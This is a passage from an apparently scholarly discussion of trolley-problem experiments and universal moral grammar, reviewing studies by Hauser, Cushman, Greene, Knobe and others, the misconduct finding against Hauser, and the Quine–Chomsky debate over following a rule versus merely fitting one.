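After giving their verdicts, visitors to the website saw two of the stories again and explained their answers. Hauser and colleagues examined the explanations of 597 people who had permitted Switch and rejected Footbridge. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it cited any factual difference between the stories as the reason for the different verdicts. This standard was generous, since a participant who said that the agent was a woman in one story and a man in the other would have met it.

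The researchers excluded 267 explanations that were blank or added something to the story. Of the remaining 330, 30% were sufficient. The figure was 41% among people who had read some moral philosophy and 27% among the others. For Loop and Man-in-Front, the researchers sought explanations from the 68 people in the follow-up who had judged the two cases differently. After similar exclusions, only three of the remaining 23 explanations were sufficient. With so few people, the true proportion could be anywhere between about 2% and 34%.

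The exclusions removed nearly half of the first group and two-thirds of the second. The excluded explanations included claims that a man's body could not stop a train, that the five would hear it coming, and that people who walk along railway lines are reckless. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people invented such claims afterwards because they could not otherwise account for their verdicts. Some probably did, but a reader who really thought that the man's body would not stop the train was judging a different story, in which pushing him achieves nothing. Her verdict on Footbridge can be explained without the principle of double effect.

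Hauser and colleagues admit that more people might have picked the right principle from a list. But they argue that this would not show that people had the principle in mind when they judged, since people can choose whichever principle best fits a verdict they have already reached.

A more detailed comparison comes from Cushman, Young and Hauser, in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006). They tested three principles on the same people:

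- **Action:** harm caused by action is worse than equivalent harm caused by omission.
- **Intention:** harm intended as a means is worse than equivalent harm foreseen as a side effect.
- **Contact:** harm caused through physical contact is worse than equivalent harm caused without it.

By "principle" they mean only a factor that consistently changes people's judgments, and they assume nothing about the mechanism behind it.

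The 332 participants rated each act on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The stories formed 18 pairs, six for each principle. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge so that his body will slow a boxcar heading for five people. Frank pushes the man instead, which adds physical contact. Jeff fails to pull a lever that would keep the man from falling, so the harm comes from an omission. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it there. Evan and Dennis both use a lever to make a man fall without touching him, but only Evan needs the boxcar to hit him.

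Participants rated Evan's act half a point lower than Dennis's. They rated Frank's about a point lower than Evan's, and Evan's 0.7 points lower than Jeff's. Ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17, including all six intention pairs, but not in one contact pair. The average difference was about half a point for the intention pairs, about the same for the contact pairs, and 0.9 points for the action pairs.

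These results support the distinction between means and side effect in a wider range of stories than the trolley cases, including one about a shark and another about a chemical. They give weaker support to Mikhail's claim that this distinction determines whether an act is forbidden or permissible. In five of the six intention pairs, the ratings differed by half a point or less on a seven-point scale. A person could rate two acts that far apart and still regard both as permissible.

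The participants then saw up to five pairs that they had judged in line with one of the principles, and explained why they had rated one act as more permissible than the other. Cushman and colleagues obtained 526 usable explanations, some of which fell into more than one category.

| Type of explanation | Action pairs | Contact pairs | Intention pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient reason | 81% | 60% | 32% |
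| Gave a reason that did not fit the verdicts | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Was unsure how to explain the verdicts | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied that there was a moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Claimed a mistake or added facts to the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

Most people could explain the action pairs, so they may have reasoned consciously from the principle that doing harm is worse than allowing it. In the contact pairs, most people could say that one agent had touched the victim and the other had not, but in 13% of the explanations they rejected the idea that this mattered. One participant felt "fooled" because pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, a view the participant now found hard to justify. It would be odd to reason consciously from a principle and then reject it a few minutes later. Cushman and colleagues think it more likely that contact influenced people intuitively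 and that they realized this only when they compared the two stories.

The intention pairs matter most for UMG. They test the distinction between means and side effect, on which Mikhail's derivations depend. People's ratings followed this distinction, yet fewer than a third of their explanations could account for the ratings, and over a fifth expressed uncertainty about how to explain them. This is roughly what one would expect if the distinction were an operative principle but not an express one. If people could have stated the intention principle as easily as the action principle, the simplest explanation would have been that they had learned it and were applying it knowingly.

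Chance could also explain why some participants had trouble justifying their ratings. Several of the differences between the paired stories were small compared with the variation between people, so some participants may have rated the means case lower by chance and had no reason to give. Cushman and colleagues partly answer this objection. The contact pairs produced differences of about the same average size, but people gave sufficient reasons for them almost twice as often. The contrast between the principles also remained when the researchers adjusted for the size of the difference in each pair.

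Some people explained their ratings by claiming to have pressed the wrong button or by adding facts to the story. The researchers checked whether these people were telling the truth about how they had reached their ratings. If they were, such explanations should have been equally common for all three principles as a share of all pairs of judgments. They were nearly twice as common for intention and contact (9% each) as for action (5%), so at least some of these people were probably making up an explanation because they could not find a real one.

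The three authors do not take their results as support for Mikhail's theory as a whole. Because people can consciously state some principles and not others, they favour a view on which several systems contribute to moral judgment, rather than Mikhail's proposal of a single mechanism that works like the analysis of a sentence. Mikhail could reply that whether someone can state a rule does not determine which system applies it. An English speaker can usually explain that "two dog" lacks a plural ending but not why "Joe is" cannot be shortened to "Joe's" at the end of a comparison, and linguists do not conclude that she has two grammars. The 2006 results show that people's conscious access to the three principles differs, but they do not settle whether one system or several apply them.

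### The misconduct finding against Hauser

Hauser was an author of both the 2006 and 2007 studies. Harvard Magazine's *Research misconduct by former Harvard professor Marc Hauser reported* (2012) says that Harvard investigated his research and found him responsible for eight instances of scientific misconduct, and that he resigned after members of his department voted against letting him teach again.

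The federal findings, published in the Federal Register as *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2012), all concern experiments with cotton-top tamarins and rhesus monkeys. The US Office of Research Integrity found, for example, that Hauser had fabricated half of the data in a graph about how tamarins learn sound patterns. In an unpublished experiment with rhesus monkeys, he recoded 201 trials. His codes differed from the originals in 36 trials, 29 times in the direction his theory predicted. Hauser neither admitted nor denied misconduct, but he accepted that the office had found evidence of it.

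The notice does not mention the trolley studies, but this does not mean that anyone examined and cleared them, because it deals with research supported by the National Institutes of Health and a Guggenheim award paid for the 2007 study. How the researchers collected the moral judgments is somewhat more reassuring. Several of the findings about the monkey research concern how Hauser coded the animals' behaviour or described that coding, whereas visitors to the website gave their verdicts themselves. Their explanations did need coding, but Young and Cushman coded them in the 2007 study, and Cushman and a colleague did so in 2006, with Young settling disagreements. Mikhail's figures also show a gap of 14 percentage points between Loop and Man-in-Front, close to the 16 points in the website sample.

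### Testing the act trees

The researchers in these experiments measured verdicts and inferred from them how people had represented the acts, which risks circularity. If a theorist draws a tree with the collision on the main line because people reject Loop, she cannot then cite the tree to explain why they reject it. She needs evidence for the tree other than the verdict.

In *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018) developed linguistic probes to obtain such evidence. These are questions about how people would describe an act. An experimenter might ask whether the woman in Loop stopped the trolley by causing it to hit the man. Someone whose tree has the collision on its main line should agree. The same description sounds wrong for Man-in-Front if the reader takes the object to be what stops the trolley. The phrase "in order to" works similarly, because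 it fits a means better than a side effect. Neither probe requires a moral verdict, so the answers can confirm or contradict the tree independently of people's moral judgments.

In the first of six studies, Levine and colleagues drew trees for two classic dilemmas and found that people's answers mostly supported the trees. Their hypothesis had not predicted some of the results, so they examined possible explanations in the next three studies. In the fifth, they applied the method to a less familiar case to show how it could settle disagreements about what people represent. In the sixth, they compared their method with another approach and argued that theirs captured people's representations better.

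The unpredicted results are a problem for the particular trees but useful for the theory, because they show that a tree can be wrong. A theorist who could redraw any tree to fit the verdict would predict nothing. For the same reason, the follow-up studies offer only a limited defense, since an explanation devised after a surprising result needs new predictions of its own before it counts for much.

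The trees also represent the agent's intentions before any deontic rule applies, and Cushman and Young (2011) found evidence for something like this order. The distinction between means and side effect affects nonmoral judgments as well as moral ones, and it seems to influence moral judgment through what people think the agent intended. The distinction between action and omission influences moral judgment mainly through what people think the agent caused.

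Supporters of UMG can accept this, but it leaves less for a specifically moral grammar to explain. If people's ordinary understanding of action already separates Loop from Man-in-Front, the moral part might be little more than a tendency to judge intended harm more severely. Mikhail's full set of rules, with its prohibition of battery and its four-part defence, would then be more elaborate than these results require.

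### How large the difference is

By 2017 many other researchers had compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect. Feltz and May combined 101 studies, some of them unpublished, with 24,058 participants. They analysed ratings and yes-or-no answers separately and divided the studies by whether the agent made personal contact with the victim in the means case but not in the side-effect case, as in Footbridge and Switch.

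For ratings, the table gives the difference between the two kinds of case in standard deviations, so that readers can compare studies that used different scales.

| Design | All studies | Contact in the means case | No such contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people rated both cases | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Different people rated each case | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.41 |

The last column is the best estimate of the distinction's effect on its own. In studies with contact, the two cases also differ in whether there is contact, so the larger figure could include a separate effect of contact, or contact could make the distinction matter more. Separating these possibilities would take experiments that vary harm as a means independently of contact or of personal force.

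In studies with yes-or-no answers, again leaving out those with contact, the odds that people permitted the act were about 2.2 times as high when the harm was a side effect as when it was a means. If 56% of people permit Loop, as in the website sample, then at those higher odds about 73% would permit Man-in-Front. Hauser and colleagues found 72%, so their result is close to the average.

Small studies can easily miss a difference of this size. Hauser and colleagues calculated that they would need 22 people for a 95% chance of detecting the difference between Switch and Footbridge, but 391 for the difference between Loop and Man-in-Front. Feltz and May report two later studies that found no difference between Loop and Man-in-Front. In Zimmerman's study, 89% of people permitted the act in each case, and in May's, 77% did. Feltz and May think that most such failures come from samples that are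 too small. May's result, for example, has a margin of error wide enough to include the average difference. But small samples do not explain why so many more people permitted Loop in these two studies than in Mikhail's (48%) or Hauser and colleagues' (56%).

The distinction extends beyond killing. Feltz and May describe a case in which bleach is flowing towards five rare books. Diverting it so that it ruins one other book as a side effect may seem acceptable, but many people find it less acceptable to use somebody else's book to block it. Some experiments have found this pattern for property damage and financial loss. Mikhail's derivations of the trolley verdicts depend on battery, which can only be committed against a person. To cover these cases, he would need a prohibition on damaging other people's property, to which the principle of double effect could apply in the same way. Criminal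 and tort law contain such rules, so this would be a natural extension. Feltz and May had too few such studies to say whether the distinction matters more or less for these harms.

Such averages can also hide differences between people. As Feltz and May point out, an average difference of half a standard deviation could arise because everyone draws the distinction weakly, or because half of the people draw it strongly, with a difference of one standard deviation, and the rest do not draw it at all. The second pattern would be harder to reconcile with a grammar that everyone shares. Mikhail could still say that everyone has the rule and that some other factor keeps half of them from applying it, but he would have to identify that factor. Studies that test the same people on many pairs of cases, with enough time between the members of each pair, could show which pattern is real.

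## Trolley findings the model does not predict

Mikhail's model forbids the act in both Footbridge and Loop, because in each case the agent's plan requires the trolley to hit a man. On the Moral Sense Test, however, about five times as many people judged the act permissible in Loop as in Footbridge. People must be responding to something besides whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and psychologists have proposed several explanations.

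### Personal force

In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues proposed the concept of personal force. An agent uses personal force when their own muscles supply the force, as in pushing someone by hand or with a rigid pole. Firing a gun or opening a trapdoor does not count, because an explosion or gravity supplies the force.

Pushing a man off a bridge usually involves touching him and standing near him. To separate these features, Greene and colleagues wrote four versions of Footbridge. People in public places in New York and Boston each read one version and rated the act's moral acceptability on a nine-point scale.

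| How the agent makes the man fall | Participants | Near the man? | Touches him? | Personal force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | 154 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pushes him with a pole | 72 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | 160 | Yes | No | No |
| Opens a trapdoor with a remote switch | 82 | No | No | No |

Personal force made a detectable difference, but distance and touch did not. People rated the pole version 0.4 standard deviations lower than the version with the nearby switch. In a second experiment, 91 people judged an agent who saves five drowning swimmers by getting rid of a speedboat passenger who cannot swim. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), their average rating was 2.3 when he pushed the passenger out, whether by hand or with an oar, and 3.3 when he accelerated so that the passenger fell off the back. Greene and colleagues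 conclude that personal force produced the apparent effect of contact in the 2006 study by Cushman and colleagues.

Personal force affects whether people permit an act at all. Greene and colleagues report that their main results also held for yes-or-no answers, where they had collected them. So it isn't enough for a defender to say that the model has only three verdicts and doesn't have to explain why people find one forbidden act worse than another.

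In all these stories the harm is a means. To find out whether personal force matters when the harm is a side effect, Greene and colleagues gave each of 366 other people one of four stories. Two were Loop and Man-in-Front. In the other two, the agent must run across a narrow footbridge to reach the switch that will turn the trolley, but a man is in the way. The agent knocks the man off by running into him in one version and has to push him aside to get past in the other, and the man falls to his death in both.

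People rated the push less acceptable than each of the other three acts, which did not differ detectably from one another. The collision also involves personal force, yet people found it about as acceptable as turning the trolley in Man-in-Front. Personal force seems to matter only when the agent uses it to carry out his plan. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Greene and colleagues found an interaction again when they reanalysed 19 stories from the 2006 study, which used the scale from 1 to 7.

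| Average rating | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |

When the harm is a means, the average is about two-thirds of a point lower with personal force than without it; when the harm is a side effect, it is slightly higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The averages for means and side effect differ by 0.67 points without personal force and 1.61 points with it. These averages come from few stories, and only three of the 19 combine personal force with harm as a means.

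Greene and colleagues suggest that people judge such acts partly with a mental system for planning bodily movements, which rejects plans to cause harm directly with the agent's own muscles. They contrast their proposal with UMG, whose legal categories do not easily account for muscular force. But their proposal still requires people to work out which events belong to the plan, which is what an act tree represents. Someone who merely recoiled from bodily violence would object to the collision on the footbridge as much as to the push.

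Mikhail's rules fit three of the four stories in that experiment. They permit Man-in-Front and the collision, and they forbid the push, because the agent gets to the switch by pushing the man. A quick test, whether the plan would work if the man were absent, misclassifies this push. The plan would work better without him, but since he is there, the agent needs to push him. Only Loop contradicts the model, because people rated it no lower than Man-in-Front. Greene and colleagues attribute the earlier difference between the two cases to the "heavy object" wording in Hauser's version of Loop.

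The failure to find a difference is some, but not strong, evidence against the model. With 152 people reading Loop and 74 reading Man-in-Front, a standard test would detect a difference of the average size in Feltz and May's meta-analysis about 80% of the time. The reanalysis of the 19 stories favours the model on this point, because the distinction mattered there even without personal force.

A defender could try to explain the effect of personal force by counting batteries. Mikhail's tree for Footbridge has three on the main line (the touch, the throw and the collision), and his tree for Loop has one. The pole version also has three, because prodding someone with a pole is battery, while the trapdoor versions lack the touch and have two. If people find an act worse the more batteries it requires, they should rate the two pushes least acceptable, then the trapdoors, then Loop, which is roughly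 the order in these experiments. Greene and colleagues speculate that people rated the trapdoor versions fairly low because dropping the man is an additional intentional harm.

But this would be a new rule, since in the model a single battery on the main line is enough to forbid an act. It also requires counting touching and throwing as two batteries. Experimenters could test it with a story in which a machine grabs a man, lifts him and drops him, which adds batteries but no personal force. If people rated this no lower than the trapdoor case, they would not be counting batteries.

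### Acting on the threat or on the victim

Waldmann and Dieterich (2007), in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb*, tested whether it matters if the agent acts on the threat or on the victim. In one dilemma, a bomb is about to kill nine guests in a restaurant. Depending on the version, someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest, or throw one guest onto the bomb. Each of 56 students at the University of Göttingen read four such dilemmas, with the threat as the target in all four or the victim as the target in all four. They rated whether the person should act on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes). In every dilemma, students leaned towards acting on the threat and against acting on the victim, and the overall difference was very large, at 1.7 standard deviations.

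In these stories, acting on the victim also meant using him as a means, so the result also fits the principle of double effect. A second experiment separated the two explanations. In its scenario, a train is about to hit a bus with ten passengers, and each of 123 students read about one way to save them that would kill two people in another bus.

| What the agent does | Target | Harm to the two | Average rating |
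|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the train onto a side track | Threat | Side effect | 4.85 |
| Turns the train onto a looping track, where the smaller bus stops it | Threat | Means | 4.74 |
| Pushes the smaller bus into the train's path | Victims | Means | 3.73 |

The students rated the looping track almost as highly as the ordinary side track, even though they were told that the train would reach the ten passengers if the smaller bus were not there. They were clearly less willing to have someone move the smaller bus.

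Waldmann and Dieterich explain this by where people direct their attention. When the agent redirects the train, people compare the two places it could go, so they compare ten victims with two. When the agent moves the smaller bus, people compare what will happen to its two passengers with what would otherwise have happened to them, which is that they would have been safe. People then give less weight to the ten in the background. They call this effect intervention myopia.

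With about 40 students in each group, the experiment would miss an average-sized difference between harm used as a means and harm caused as a side effect slightly more than half the time. The small sample does not explain why the students recommended turning the train onto the looping track, which the model classifies as impermissible. They were judging whether the person *should* do it, which is a more demanding question than whether it is permissible.

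Waldmann and Dieterich concede that people may still think it immoral to use others as means, since moving a victim into danger is one way of doing so. The footbridge collision is also a problem for their account, because the agent changes the victim's path and people hardly mind. Greene and colleagues note that the account still works if it applies only to agents who move the victim on purpose. It then depends on the agent's plan as well as the target of his action, as the account based on personal force does.

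### The agent's role

Act trees leave out who the agent is. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) describes an earlier experiment that compared two versions of Switch with the same causes, effects and intentions. It found that 84% of people permitted turning the trolley when the agent was a passenger on it, but only 65% did when she was a bystander.

Gold and colleagues then asked 1,215 people to judge either this dilemma or a television game show with the same structure. In the game, a ball is rolling towards the tokens of five contestants, who will lose their winnings if it reaches the tokens. Peter can press a button that sends the ball towards one other contestant's token instead. In the train story, people thought it more right for a passenger to act than for a bystander. But in the game, when contestants stood to lose £200,000 each, people thought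 it more right for an audience member to press the button than for a fellow contestant. When only £10 each was at stake, Peter's role made no clear difference.

Mikhail could reply that the law gives some people special duties. A trolley driver, for instance, is responsible for safety in a way that a passer-by is not, and Mikhail deliberately leaves such relationships out of the model. Adding a rule about duties would be reasonable, but it would have to explain why being involved makes it better to act on the train and worse to act in the game. No obvious legal category explains this difference.

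The participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how far Peter intended the harm to the one person. The average was 3.1 for the train and about 3.7 for both versions of the game. All the averages are below the midpoint, as one would expect if people regard the harm as a side effect. But the ratings differed even though the causal structure was the same, so participants must be using something else in the story when they assign intentions.

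### The order of the cases

People's verdicts on Loop also depend on what they have just read. In *Putting the Trolley in Order*, Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011) found that people judge the act in Loop less permissible after reading a story in which the agent pushes someone than after reading Switch. They argue that this undermines the use of intuitions about Loop as evidence. If they are right, some of the support for Mikhail's model is weaker, and so is the objection to the principle of double effect that philosophers have often based on the intuition that Loop is permissible.

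Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that the order of the stories changes only verdicts on acts that people normally accept, and only when the preceding story contains an act that people reject. Their experiment largely confirmed this. Someone who has just condemned the push in Footbridge may therefore judge Switch more strictly, but approving of Switch does not make people more lenient about Footbridge.

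Expertise does not seem to reduce the effect of presentation order on people's answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) describe their earlier finding that order shifted professional philosophers' answers to familiar dilemmas no less than other people's. In a draft of the 2015 paper, *Ethicists' Judgments*, they report that the shifts were no smaller after a compulsory delay in which participants were encouraged to consider different versions of the scenario. The shifts were also no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue.

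Part of this may fit UMG, since years of conscious study may do little to change verdicts that come from an unconscious system. But the order effects are another sign that moral intuitions are less stable than grammatical ones. They cannot explain why a majority judged Loop permissible on the Moral Sense Test, because those figures come from each person's first answer.

### Moral judgment and the shape of the act tree

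The results so far concern how people use an act tree, or what else they consider. Knobe's *Action trees and moral judgment* reports a series of experiments that appear to show that people's moral judgments also change how they represent the action. This complicates the natural hypothesis that people first construct a tree and then use it to make a moral judgment.

Knobe's best-known example, from 2003, suggests how this might happen. The chairman of a company approves a programme to make money, knowing that it will harm the environment. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme will help the environment instead, most people say that he did not help it intentionally. In both stories he wants to make money, knows how the programme will affect the environment and does not care about that effect.

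The model uses act trees to explain verdicts, so the explanation is circular if verdicts also shape the trees. Suppose that an act is forbidden if the harm is on the main line of its tree, and that readers put the harm on the main line if they find the act forbidden. A reader could then consistently forbid the act and regard the harm as a means, or permit it and regard the harm as a side effect, and the rules would not determine which verdict she should give. The linguistic probes developed by Levine and colleagues would also be less useful. A person who says that the woman in Loop stopped the trolley "by" causing it to hit the man might be describing the act that way because she already disapproves of it.

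One reply is that moral terms are already part of the conversion rules. In Mikhail's model, the reader marks effects as good or bad before deciding what the agent intended, so changing the effect from harm to help should change the tree. The circularity arises only if the *verdict* on the act also influences the tree. Experimenters could test for this by keeping the harm the same and changing whether the act is justified, for instance by making the chairman's programme the only way to prevent a famine. If people then stopped calling the harm intentional, the verdict would be the likely cause.

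The chairman example is still a problem for this reply. Mikhail's reader presumes that an agent intends good effects and would avoid bad ones, so if the effect's value makes any difference, she should see help as more intentional than harm, but people see harm as more intentional. Mikhail could answer that the ordinary word "intentionally" covers harm that someone knowingly causes, as the legal phrase "purposely or knowingly" does, and that people can use it of an effect on a side branch. That would explain the choice of word but not a change in the tree itself, which Knobe claims to have found, so the reply would fail if people also said that the chairman harmed the environment *in order to* make money.

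Another reply is that people go through the story twice. On the first pass they build a tree using only basic values and derive a verdict from it. On the second they revise the tree to fit the verdict, perhaps because they are preparing to blame someone. The model would describe the first pass, while questions asked after the verdict would reflect the second. Cushman and Young found that the means/side-effect distinction affects nonmoral judgments, which gives this reply some support because it suggests that at least part of the tree does not depend on a moral verdict. Experimenters could test the reply directly by describing the causes and effects, asking about the structure of the act, and only then revealing something that changes its moral status. If people do go through the story twice, their early answers should fit Mikhail's tree, and answers given after the reveal should move away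 from it.

### Predicting the size and speed of the shifts

Cohen and Quinlan (2025), in *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems*, criticize dual-process theory for making only directional predictions, for example that fewer people will approve of pushing a man than of pulling a lever. Such a prediction has a good chance of being right even if the theory behind it is wrong. They use a more mathematical model, Psychological Value Theory, to predict both what people choose and how quickly, and they test it in three experiments.

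The model treats a dilemma as a choice between options of different value. In such models, choices become faster and more consistent as the difference in value grows. Cohen and Quinlan explain the changes across trolley variants with a response bias, a leaning towards one answer that is separate from the values being compared. A person might compare the same five lives with the same one life in Switch and in Footbridge, but start out closer to refusing in Footbridge. She would then refuse more often, and would tend to take longer when she did agree to push the man.

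Mikhail's rules don't predict how quickly people decide, and taken literally they predict that everyone will forbid Loop. To fit the actual figures, a defender has to read the rules as predicting only that fewer people will permit Loop than Man-in-Front. Cohen and Quinlan criticise this kind of directional prediction. Their value model uses a bias to describe how far people lean towards refusing in a given story, but it doesn't explain why pushing a man creates more bias than pulling a lever does. If researchers estimate the bias from people's choices in each variant, they cannot use it to predict choices in a variant that nobody has tried. Act trees, personal force or the target of the intervention could each explain the difference in bias, so the value model competes less with Mikhail's rules than with the assumption that a rule gives the same verdict every time.

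### Performance errors around a fixed competence

Defenders of UMG can reply to all these findings that the rules make up people's moral competence, and that order, personal force and the rest interfere when people apply it. Linguists make similar claims about grammar, with good reason. Most English speakers at first reject "The horse raced past the barn fell", although it is grammatical and means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell. They have no trouble with "The horse ridden past the barn fell", which has the same structure, and most accept the original once somebody explains it. Linguists can thus identify the cause of the mistake (readers take "raced" as the main verb), predict which sentences will produce it, and remove it.

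Order effects are the most promising moral counterpart, since nobody believes that a moral rule refers to the previous story in a questionnaire. But random noise would make people more lenient as often as stricter, and order effects don't, so a defender of the model needs a specific cause. She might propose that condemning a push makes people notice battery in the next story even when it is only a side effect. Switch should then seem worse after a story about battery than after an equally objectionable one about fraud. Order effects also persist after a delay, which counts against her explanation, but not conclusively, because the participants had time to think about the dilemma but weren't told what had influenced them. A better test would tell them about the influence and see whether their verdicts converged.

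Personal force is harder to dismiss in this way. Cushman and Greene note that it influences people's intuitions even though they tend to regard it as morally irrelevant, and a defender of the model might take this as a sign that it affects only performance. Yet in the 2006 study by Cushman and colleagues, people disowned the distinction between means and side effect slightly more often than they disowned contact. If disowning a factor on reflection shows that it is mere interference, the same argument applies equally to Mikhail's central distinction.

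In *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, Knobe (2010) considers the same kind of reply to his own findings: people's basic ability to understand minds and causes might be free of moral considerations, and other factors might interfere when they use it. He rejects this view, saying that moral considerations "figure in the fundamental competencies people use to make sense of the world" (quoted in Danks, Rose and Machery, *Demoralizing causation*). Showing again that moral considerations influence people's answers cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect that.

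The reply becomes unfalsifiable if theorists can attribute any mismatch to performance after seeing the data. Suppose a rival theorist claims that the only principle at work in these cases is a ban on harming people by personal force. That rule permits Switch, Loop and Man-in-Front and forbids Footbridge, matching the majority's answers on the Moral Sense Test. The rival can attribute the lower approval of Loop to the words "heavy object". Mikhail's rules match the majority on every case except Loop, but he can attribute the many answers permitting Loop to some other influence. If neither theorist has to support these explanations with separate evidence, both theories fit every result.

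Defenders of UMG can attribute results it does not predict to other influences on judgment, and there are many. *Minimal Virtues in Ethical Cognition*, a set of lecture notes on Greene's theory, quotes a 2012 review by Waldmann, Nagel and Wiegmann, who found that almost all the incidental features of trolley stories affect people's judgments, including how the story describes the victim. They think it "hopeless to look for the one and only explanation". The notes add that Greene's supporters could explain away unwelcome results in the same way, so this reply does not favour UMG over dual-process theory. A defender of either theory would have to name the interfering factor in advance, measure it in another task, and predict whose verdicts it will change and in which direction.

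For Loop, the linguistic probes offer a more direct test. Researchers could ask participants how they understand the act, preferably before asking for a verdict, and then look at the answers of those who permit it. If most of these people think the trolley would have stopped anyway, they have built a different tree from Mikhail's, and his deontic rules may still be correct. If they agree that the woman saved the five by causing the trolley to hit the man, they have built the tree he expects but not applied his rule to it. A defender of the model would then need evidence that something stopped them from applying it. Without that evidence, the natural conclusion would be that they do not have the rule.

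## Following an unconscious rule as against merely fitting one

Even if Mikhail's rules predicted every verdict on every trolley case, it wouldn't follow that people use those rules. Consider two computer programs that say whether a year is a leap year. One applies the rule that a leap year is divisible by four, unless it is a century year that is not divisible by 400. The other looks the year up in a stored list covering 1901 to 2099. Within that period the two programs always agree, so both fit the rule, but the rule guides only the first. A rule guides a system if the rule itself, or an internal state with the same content, helps to produce the system's outputs.

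According to universal moral grammar, unconscious rules guide moral judgment. The trolley experiments mainly show which rules fit people's judgments, not whether people follow those rules. Similarly, a machine's verdicts can match people's without revealing how the machine reaches them, and engineers cannot tell how it will judge an unfamiliar case unless they know what produces its verdicts.

### Quine's schoolboys and Chomsky's reply

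The distinction comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who used it to question Chomsky's linguistics. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), he imagined two English grammars, one old-fashioned and one streamlined, that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar and boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding it.

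For Quine, guiding is "a matter of cause and effect", and a rule guides someone only if she knows it and can state it. By that standard, an operative principle that people cannot state could never guide them, and UMG would be false by definition. His more serious challenge is to an intermediate position he found in Chomsky, that speakers unconsciously follow one set of rules rather than another that yields exactly the same sentences. Quine did not call this impossible, but he asked what evidence could show it. Speakers' judgments about sentences cannot, because both sets of rules predict the same judgments. Asking speakers how the words of a sentence really group together doesn't help either, because linguists do not yet know what would make one grouping the real one. Quine suggested looking at what else speakers are disposed to do, such as which transformations of a sentence they accept.

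Chomsky replied that linguists face an ordinary scientific problem. In any science, several theories may fit the existing observations, and researchers look for further evidence to choose between them. Language learning is one source of such evidence. If two grammars sort sentences identically, but a theory of what every child starts with explains how children could arrive at the first and not the second, linguists have a reason to attribute the first to adult speakers. On this view, a speaker has tacit knowledge of a grammar if her mind is in a state that the grammar describes and that helps to explain her speech, whether or not she can report it.

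In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine, but disagrees with it. King prefers the philosopher Michael Devitt's approach, which distinguishes rules that describe the structure of sentences from rules the mind follows to process them. On this view, linguists could discover the structural rules without settling how speakers process sentences. Psychologists may likewise be able to discover Mikhail's rules without settling how people make moral judgments.

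Quine's problem is most severe when two sets of rules give the same verdict in every possible case. Rival accounts of moral judgment usually differ on some cases, so new cases can sometimes distinguish them. Researchers can also collect evidence other than verdicts, as Levine and colleagues did with their linguistic probes. But those probes mostly support the claim that people represent acts in something like Mikhail's trees, and do not show that people then apply his deontic rules.

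### One principle or two systems

Ron Mallon (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy Inside and Out*, distinguishes the external project of finding principles that capture people's moral judgments from the internal project of describing the mental mechanisms that produce those judgments. Mallon argues that success in the external project gives no reason to expect a mechanism that corresponds to each principle.

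He illustrates this with a proposal by the philosopher Shaun Nichols about the principle of double effect. Nichols suggests that the principle's conditions on intention and on the balance of good and bad effects might come from two separate systems. One applies prohibitions, such as the one against murder, to intended harm. The other works out which option has the best results. In Loop, a prohibition applies because the agent intends the man to be hit. In Man-in-Front, none applies, and the second system favours saving five people even though one dies. The two systems together produce judgments that fit the principle of double effect, although neither system contains it.

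On Mallon's view, the trolley data cannot rule out the possibility that many mechanisms produce the verdicts. Widespread agreement about the cases might suggest that everyone shares whatever produces them, but that could be one mechanism or hundreds. People's justifications do not support UMG either. If people make them up afterwards, they are not evidence of how the verdicts arose. If they partly reflect the real process, the mixture of unreconciled reasons people give looks more like the product of several mechanisms than of one.

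Mallon also thinks moral competence may include different things in the two projects. In one study he cites, people facing trolley dilemmas favoured relatives and friends over strangers. Suppose people have an evolved mechanism that makes them judge a death as worse the more closely the victim is related to them. Rawls would probably set such judgments aside as distorted by self-interest, but a psychologist describing the mechanism could not, because favouring relatives is part of how it works. A theory that idealises as Rawls does might therefore fit people's considered judgments well but misdescribe the mechanism behind them.

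In their reply, Hauser and colleagues accept the distinction and say that they are looking for principles in the head, with a good description of people's judgments as a necessary first step. They think that the systems that represent actions, causes and intentions are not specific to morality, and that the moral faculty only combines these representations into a verdict. But they concede that they cannot yet say whether the action, intention and contact principles from the 2006 study belong to this faculty, or whether they influence judgment earlier, while people are still working out what happened. This is a large concession, because it means the trolley results have not yet tested whether specifically moral rules exist.

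Mikhail's use of legal terms makes it harder to establish that people follow his rules rather than merely fit them. Demont (2013), in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, objects that it is unclear how a legal definition, such as that of battery, relates to the computational states inside a person. If the concept is innate, a researcher would need a way to verify that a child tacitly understands battery as touching someone without express, implied or hypothetical consent, and Demont finds it hard to imagine one. A child who protests when someone is pushed might have this concept, or might only dislike seeing people hurt.

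### Feelings about killing and helping

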